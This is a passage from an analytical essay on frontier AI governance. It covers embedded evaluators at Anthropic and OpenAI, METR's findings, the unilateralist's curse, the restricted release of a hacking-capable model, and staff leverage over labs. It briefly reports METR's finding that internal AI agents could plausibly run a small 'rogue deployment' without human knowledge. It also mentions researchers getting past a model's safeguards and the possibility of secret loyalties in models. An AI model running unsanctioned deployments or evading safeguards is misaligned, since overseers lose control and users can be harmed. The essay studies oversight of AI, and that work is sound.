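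Finally, the lab decides how to respond. Anthropic planned changes to its risk report after METR's criticism. OpenAI widened the monitoring of its internal AI agents after METR's review found gaps in it. Neither company had to act, although ignoring a published criticism would have made it somewhat less credible.

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture,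 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the calculations inside models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details below come partly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

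| Evaluator | Lab | Staff and time | What it can examine | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, with access close to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
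| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Not announced | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Work stays within the agreed run and resources |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models, during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

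In September, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, though it has chosen credible partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing".

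OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved, but they may not learn enough in the time available. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect this.

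Transluce is barred from publishing about internal-only models, which leaves the largest gap in what the public can learn. Apollo's argument is about these models, since they can do harm before anyone outside knows they exist. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them. That could help correct a fault, but the committee is still part of the organisation being evaluated.

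Several of the agreements let evaluators disclose the limits on what they could check. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. These disclosures stop a lab from presenting a restricted inspection as a complete one, though readers still don't learn what was withheld.

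Some of OpenAI's restrictions also have a good purpose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. An evaluator that found a way around a safeguard and published it the same day would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about how fast a lab is moving, which nobody can exploit in that way.

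### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed result so far concerns how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

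METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

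When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Choosing between such explanations takes specialist knowledge, and the most useful evidence is largely secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

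That reason deserves some weight, since a rival could use the same details to catch up. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The published estimate gives rival labs some of what they would need for a pacing agreement, because they can see roughly how fast Anthropic is moving without learning how it does so. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check METR's choice among them, so they have to trust a handful of people. A second evaluator with different methods could reduce that dependence by examining the same files, which would not need to be published.

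METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

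The difference mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based that on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have hastened the decision, but the timing alone can't show that.

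The public statement in August was not false, but it had a weakness that no test of a released model would have exposed. To find it, someone had to read both versions and understand the calculation behind them.

### Evaluators' staff, pay and moves to labs

METR offers pay of up to $503,000 a year but had only 35 staff in August, and not all of them test models. Its progress report for March to June mentions new operations and policy staff as well as researchers from leading doctoral programmes. METR (2025) estimated that it would need about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in total. Two of OpenAI's top researchers can together receive more than that in a year.

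Comparable figures are missing for Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and the two main government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The total number of people doing this work is therefore unknown, as is how far public salaries fall short of METR's. Government bodies also draw partly on METR's expertise. According to its home page, the nonprofit is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

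There are also no figures on how many evaluators later join a lab. In the best-known move, Beth Barnes went the other way, leaving OpenAI and later founding METR. Still, evaluators could soften their criticism in the hope of a much better-paid job at a lab, as government officials could, even if few ever get one. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cool-off periods, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously.

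A lab can also try to buy an evaluator outright. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But an evaluator is in a different position from a public inspector if the lab it evaluates might buy it, particularly when its first duty is to help that lab's researchers.

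### Can a small group of evaluators check every lab?

With so few labs, a small group could in principle cover them all. METR's study at Anthropic took about two and a half people. Similar year-round studies at five labs would take 12 or 13 people, about a third of METR's staff of 35, while 15 labs would take more people than METR has. With teams of six, like the one now at Anthropic, five labs would take 30 people.

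Evaluators who see several labs can also learn things that no single lab knows. METR had access to four companies early in 2026 and concluded that their internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The four companies made up much of the American frontier, but SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs did not take part, so METR could not assess the whole field even though it was small.

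But concentration also makes each lab's permission more valuable to evaluators. With five frontier labs instead of 20, losing access to one would cut an evaluator off from a fifth of the field, and perhaps from its best evidence about the most advanced models. Evaluators therefore have more reason to accept a redaction or soften a criticism. METR's account of its pilot supports this worry, although METR stands by its conclusions.

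Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest.

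A standard that strict would probably exclude many of the people who can do the work, because so many of them trained together and socialise with each other. Gyges' argument also proves less than the essay's title suggests. METR published two findings that were awkward for Anthropic within two months of that essay, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after METR criticised it. Evaluators with close ties to a lab can evidently find faults and report them. It is much less certain that they would do so if a finding threatened the lab's survival or their own access.

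Shared evaluation methods are a problem as well as social ties. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has spent years studying the same kinds of deception in OpenAI's models. If their methods overlook a flaw, both labs may pass. Choosing evaluators from other fields would help, and Anthropic's work with a biosecurity group and its talks with Hugging Face are steps in that direction. But new evaluators need skill as well as independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

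Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two roles are more alike in their daily work than in their authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't make them leave, whereas an AI lab can end a voluntary arrangement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic supplies the premises, models and free computing for the work. OpenAI decides whether to admit each Transluce employee and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all of which are reasonable grounds.

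Competition between labs can help outside evaluators get access. Altman promised employee-level access only after Anthropic had done so, and critics can now compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. If one lab employed nearly everyone working on frontier AI, inspectors would have only one lab to visit, but that lab would face no pressure from a more open competitor to let them in. The outside audits promised in the White House Accord have a similar weakness, since a lab that must hire an auditor can still look for an undemanding one.

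## What follows when one lab's decision settles the outcome

An evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the lab that built it usually decides whether to release it. If several labs can build the same dangerous model, the least careful one decides for everybody, because the others' restraint doesn't keep the model from the public. If only one lab can build it, that lab's judgement is final, and nobody else can correct a mistaken release or supply a useful model that the lab wrongly holds back.

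### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem of the least careful actor. The curse arises when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

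If each of *N* labs has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 27% with three labs and 65% with ten. This can happen without greed or recklessness. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The lab with the most optimistic estimate still decides the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

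But having many labs helps when a model is worth releasing. Suppose each lab also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful model too dangerous to release. The table compares several ways of deciding.

| Who decides | Dangerous model released | Useful model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 10% | 10% |
| Three labs, any of which can release | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten labs, any of which can release | 65.1% | Almost 0% |
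| Three labs, by majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three labs, each with a veto | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Whether one lab is better than three rivals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If dangerous and useful models are equally common, one lab does better as long as releasing a dangerous model harms society at least 0.6 times as much as withholding a useful one. If useful models are ten times as common, releasing a dangerous model has to do at least about six times as much harm. Releasing a model that could help someone cause mass deaths would easily meet that condition, but releasing one that gives bad financial advice might not.

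A majority vote among three labs is better than letting any lab act alone or letting one dominant lab decide, because two labs would have to make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recommend such votes where the parties can organise them. They also consider letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. This removes the group's bias towards acting but leaves everyone exposed to that member's errors, as a single dominant lab would. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for joint decisions than for merging labs. However, a vote works only if the losing side complies, and a joint refusal to release a model could break antitrust law.

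### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that labs err independently. Labs with similar staff and tests make correlated errors, which weaken the curse. If three labs share a single judgement half the time, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 27% to 19%. But the vote becomes less useful, because its error rate rises from 2.8% to 6.4%.

The labs in the example are also equally careful, which real labs are not. If two labs each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model and a third has a 40% chance, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Closing the third lab would lower this to about 10%, and bringing it up to the others' standard would lower it to 14%. Raising the third lab's standard would therefore achieve most of the benefit of closing it, and a regulator could do that without reducing the number of labs.

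Labs can also differ in capability. While only the leading lab can build a given model, its rivals' carelessness doesn't affect whether that model gets built, so the unilateralist's curse begins when they catch up.

Communication can help an over-optimistic lab see its mistake. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know, and that the evidence may be dangerous to share. A lab that can't consult the others could instead demand stronger evidence before it acts, though racing pressure pushes labs to act on weaker evidence. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should wait until the estimate is 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, a full standard deviation.

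Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, replied in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that institutions often keep the curse under control. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials will look for those effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups. His example suggests that the risk depends partly on whether anyone can catch a lab's mistake in time, which is much harder with an open-weight model than with one that runs only on the lab's own servers.

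### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 one lab had a capability that its rivals apparently lacked. During tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would withhold the model from the public and give it to selected organisations to secure their software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

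Government bodies and other outsiders had tested the model, but Anthropic made the decision to restrict it. Anthropic states in the system card, a safety report published with the model, that its policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction. Less cautious managers could therefore have released the model without breaking that policy, just as OpenAI could later have chosen not to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before allowing this, the company had reviewed that version's alignment for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models.

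| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos-class model | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations as well | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| 9 June | The public, with safeguards | Anthropic |
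| 12 June | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with a US government order |
| 1 July | The public again | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order |

The restriction did not fully work even at the start. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

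Outside evidence broadly supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

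Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who objected that people were hearing about a powerful model they couldn't evaluate themselves. The British tests partly address that objection, but restricted access still made the public debate worse. Some critics used results from an early version of Mythos Preview to argue that it was no better than GPT-5.5, but that version was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had.

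A model of the same class was generally available 63 days after the restriction began. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough for general use. Anthropic's statements don't explain what changed in that week, though in the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

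The public did not get the full capability. Anthropic says in its launch announcement that separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. In a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models.

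The restriction gave defenders time, and by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This worked only because no careless rival had released a similar model, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's lead made careful release possible, but it also let one company decide who could defend themselves first.

### When the government became the decider

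The White House also weighed in on that choice, opposing a plan in late April to extend access to about 120 organisations. According to The Next Web, officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency was among the users.

On 12 June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, which was a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past some of the safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It trained a new safeguard against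 the technique anyway, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the problem look small. If it is accurate, the government wrongly withheld a useful model, which is the mistake a single decision-maker is more likely to make than several rivals are. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that the order gave no specific reasons and did not follow a transparent process set out in law. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A regulator with power over every lab can stop the least careful one, but its own errors affect all of them.

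### The argument from concentrated power

The danger discussed so far comes from honest mistakes. But a lab or government that can decide alone may also serve its own interests, and in that case one person's freedom to act against everyone else's judgement can protect the public. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War even though most of his peers with the same access would presumably have objected.

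Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, consider how a single Western AGI project would affect such checks. The project would employ nearly everyone able to recognise misconduct in its models. These employees could still object or resign, but no rival would be left to win customers by exposing the misconduct.

Secret loyalties in a model would be harder to find for the same reason. A sole developer could also keep its best models for itself, whereas a lab with rivals has to sell strong models to keep its customers. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group with exclusive use of such models could stage a coup and hold power permanently.

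A single project would probably also have closer ties with the government, because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to six. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

In April the Trump administration was seeking wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). After the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power. But it had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. When one lab refuses, the government can look for another supplier. This makes a refusal less effective at preventing the use, but probably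 makes it easier for the lab to refuse and survive. A government that depended on a single project would have much more reason to force it to comply.

Supporters of a single project can reply that its designers could build in checks. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project could be required to publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and the law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. Outside experts with guaranteed access could provide some of the scrutiny that now comes from rivals.

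Hadshar and Davidson answer that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A lab that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals. A sole project that drops a rule loses nothing unless someone enforces the rule, and by then the project may be too powerful for anyone to do so. This difference is real, but their preferred arrangement also depends on policy, because they expect the government to restrain racing between several labs and make sure each is secure. If that policy failed, the labs could still check one another, but they would also still be racing.

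They conclude only that a single project is "probably net bad", and list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure more than one project, regulation might fail to slow the race, or someone might design effective checks on a single project. They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government manages whichever it chooses. Their argument applies less strongly to a merger that leaves three labs instead of six, because the remaining labs could still expose each other's misconduct.

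Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so ending the race could reduce it by less than ten percentage points. A greater danger of dictatorship might outweigh that reduction. Gan's main example assumes a far higher risk, and removing one of three racing labs lowers that risk by 22 percentage points. Someone who accepts that assumption could share all of Hadshar and Davidson's fears about power and still want fewer labs.

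## What power scarce researchers have over their labs

When one lab can decide for everyone, its researchers may be the only people able to change a decision before it takes effect. They have this power, called employee leverage, because the lab can't easily replace them. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive. Researchers who press for caution have had much less success, and the clearest exception dates from 2018.

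### When a threat to leave has force

A threat to resign works best when the staff are hard to replace, enough of them act together, and they have somewhere else to go. Concentrating talent in a few labs makes some of these conditions more likely and others less likely.

Brookings contrasts frontier labs with ordinary technology companies, where thousands of people could do most of the jobs. If a handful of labs employ nearly everyone who can advance frontier AI, a lab that loses researchers has to hire replacements from its rivals. But a larger lab can cope better with a given number of departures. If thirty researchers quit in protest, a lab with 100 experts loses 30% of them, while a merged lab with 300 loses 10%.

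People who share an employer can organise more easily, because they can talk in private and find out how many colleagues agree with them. But their employer controls many of the channels they use. A former Google employee told Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after a staff revolt in 2018.

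Concentration most clearly weakens researchers' leverage by leaving them fewer places to go. A researcher who objects to her lab's policy needs another lab that has both a vacancy and a different policy. If every other lab independently has a 50% chance of adopting the same policy, the chance that she has no acceptable alternative is 3% with six labs in total and 25% with three. If hers is the only lab, she has to leave frontier work. The real chances are probably higher, because labs that face the same customers and the same government tend to adopt the same policies.

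New labs add less to researchers' choice of employer than one would expect from their number. Fortune (2026) reported that new labs may struggle to get enough chips for the research they want to do, because the established labs buy so many that suppliers serve those labs first. At the time, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was losing staff to OpenAI.

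### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that built its models. The board could put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. Tasha McCauley, one of its directors, later testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

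On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as a director. Brockman then quit the company. Helen Toner, another director, testified in 2026 that the board dismissed Altman because of a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, were drawing up papers for a new subsidiary to employ the departing staff. On Sunday the board turned down Altman's attempt to return and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

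On Monday, OpenAI staff circulated a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 500 people had signed when Fortune (2023) first reported on it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and whom colleagues had since pressed to change sides. He has testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

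The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Loyalty to Altman probably explains some of the signatures, but most of the staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders at an $86 billion valuation. If current staff had owned all of those shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the deal in doubt. After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would continue.

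Investors also gained from the threat. The day before the letter appeared, Fortune (2023) pointed out that investors could pressure the board through employees who feared losing the sale. One venture capital firm reportedly helped draft the letter.

Many OpenAI employees who signed the open letter didn't want to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that staff told Business Insider they saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. A former employee described the threat to leave as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

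The board had little way of knowing that the threat was partly a bluff, because Microsoft's offer looked real. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had estimated the cost of hiring Altman and his colleagues at nearly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Either sum is more than $30 million for each OpenAI employee. Other companies were also recruiting, so staff could have left without joining Microsoft.

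Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). It also changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors had legal control of the company but could not make its staff stay. If they had held firm, nearly the same people could have done much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

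Staff therefore had enough leverage to defeat a body that OpenAI had set up partly as a safety check. It is less certain whether the decision they defeated was about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Luciano-Adams, however, lists safety protocols among the concerns that directors raised. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but doubted that Altman would tell them about one.

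The staff also had a reasonable complaint about how the board had acted. WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but had rushed the decision, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The board might have kept the support of more staff if it had prepared its case and explained it.

The longer-term effect on oversight is easier to see in who joined the board. Nadella testified that he had vetoed some candidates and proposed "mostly general business leaders", because he didn't think the challenge was safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Both were testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Campbell was a witness for Musk, who runs a rival lab. But Nadella had no reason to help Musk, and his account supports hers.

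### When staff ask for restraint

Brookings argues that researchers care more about risk than their managers do, and have less reason to maximise the value of the company's shares. The events of 2023 cast some doubt on the claim about shares. Cases in which staff asked for caution are a better test of whether researchers care more about risk, and of whether labs listen to them.

| Action | What staff asked for | What followed | Did the action cause it? |
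|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | An end to Google's work on drone footage | Google did not renew the contract | Very probably |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | Some protections, several of them older than the letter | Mostly not |
| Resignations from OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 | Higher priority for safety, in at least one case | A new safety committee, but both teams closed | Possibly the committee |
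| "We Will Not Be Divided" letter, 2026 | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Google and OpenAI signed; OpenAI promised changes | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | No classified military work | Google signed the next day | No visible effect |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | Labs and their leaders backed pacing | At most partly |

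Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. The next month about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019.

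The employees' protest is the most likely reason Google didn't renew the contract. Google had a commercial reason to continue, because it expected the work to grow from a $9 million contract to $250 million a year, as The Intercept (2018) reported. But more than 700 academics had also called on Google to withdraw, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to the employees. The concession was also limited, since Google finished the existing contract and didn't promise to refuse other military work on AI. It later published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but removed it in February 2025.

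### Military contracts in 2026

The same dispute arose again in 2026 but ended differently. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to refuse too. They objected to using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

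In the letter, staff at rival labs tried to act together. The signatories thought the government was exploiting each company's fear that its rivals would accept the terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was a sensible answer to a collective action problem, but it showed only where staff stood, so each company still did not know what its rivals' managers would do.

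OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. After protests from staff, the resignation of at least one senior employee and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff probably contributed, but customers were also applying pressure, and Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed.

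Google's staff failed to stop a deal for classified military work in 2026. On 27 April, more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject such work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed. Google confirmed the deal the next day, according to The Next Web. The letter came too late to affect the negotiations, but earlier objections had also failed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures without changing Google's position.

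The contract says Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. One of them thought OpenAI's contract did guarantee some protection against mass surveillance.

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for their weaker position. Layoffs and automation have made many technology workers easier to replace, and Google's managers have made it harder to organise. Many employees did not know about the deal. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and of the leading American labs offered such contracts, only Anthropic had refused. A researcher who left Google over the contract therefore had few places to go, and Google could say it was only doing what its rivals did.

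Some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain launched a campaign in May that would create the first union at a frontier lab, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. After talks with managers failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts it at 1,200. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith.

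Union organisers want staff to have the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on technology that automates killing. A union could help staff who have no acceptable lab to move to by letting them bargain without leaving. But British law normally obliges an unwilling employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would gain this right only if Google agreed to it. Some staff still see resignation as the only option. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind over its military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

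Military use overlaps only partly with safety. A lab's decision to accept or refuse weapons contracts doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous or how thoroughly it tests them. These cases are more useful as evidence of how labs respond when staff object to profitable work.

### Two letters about AI risk
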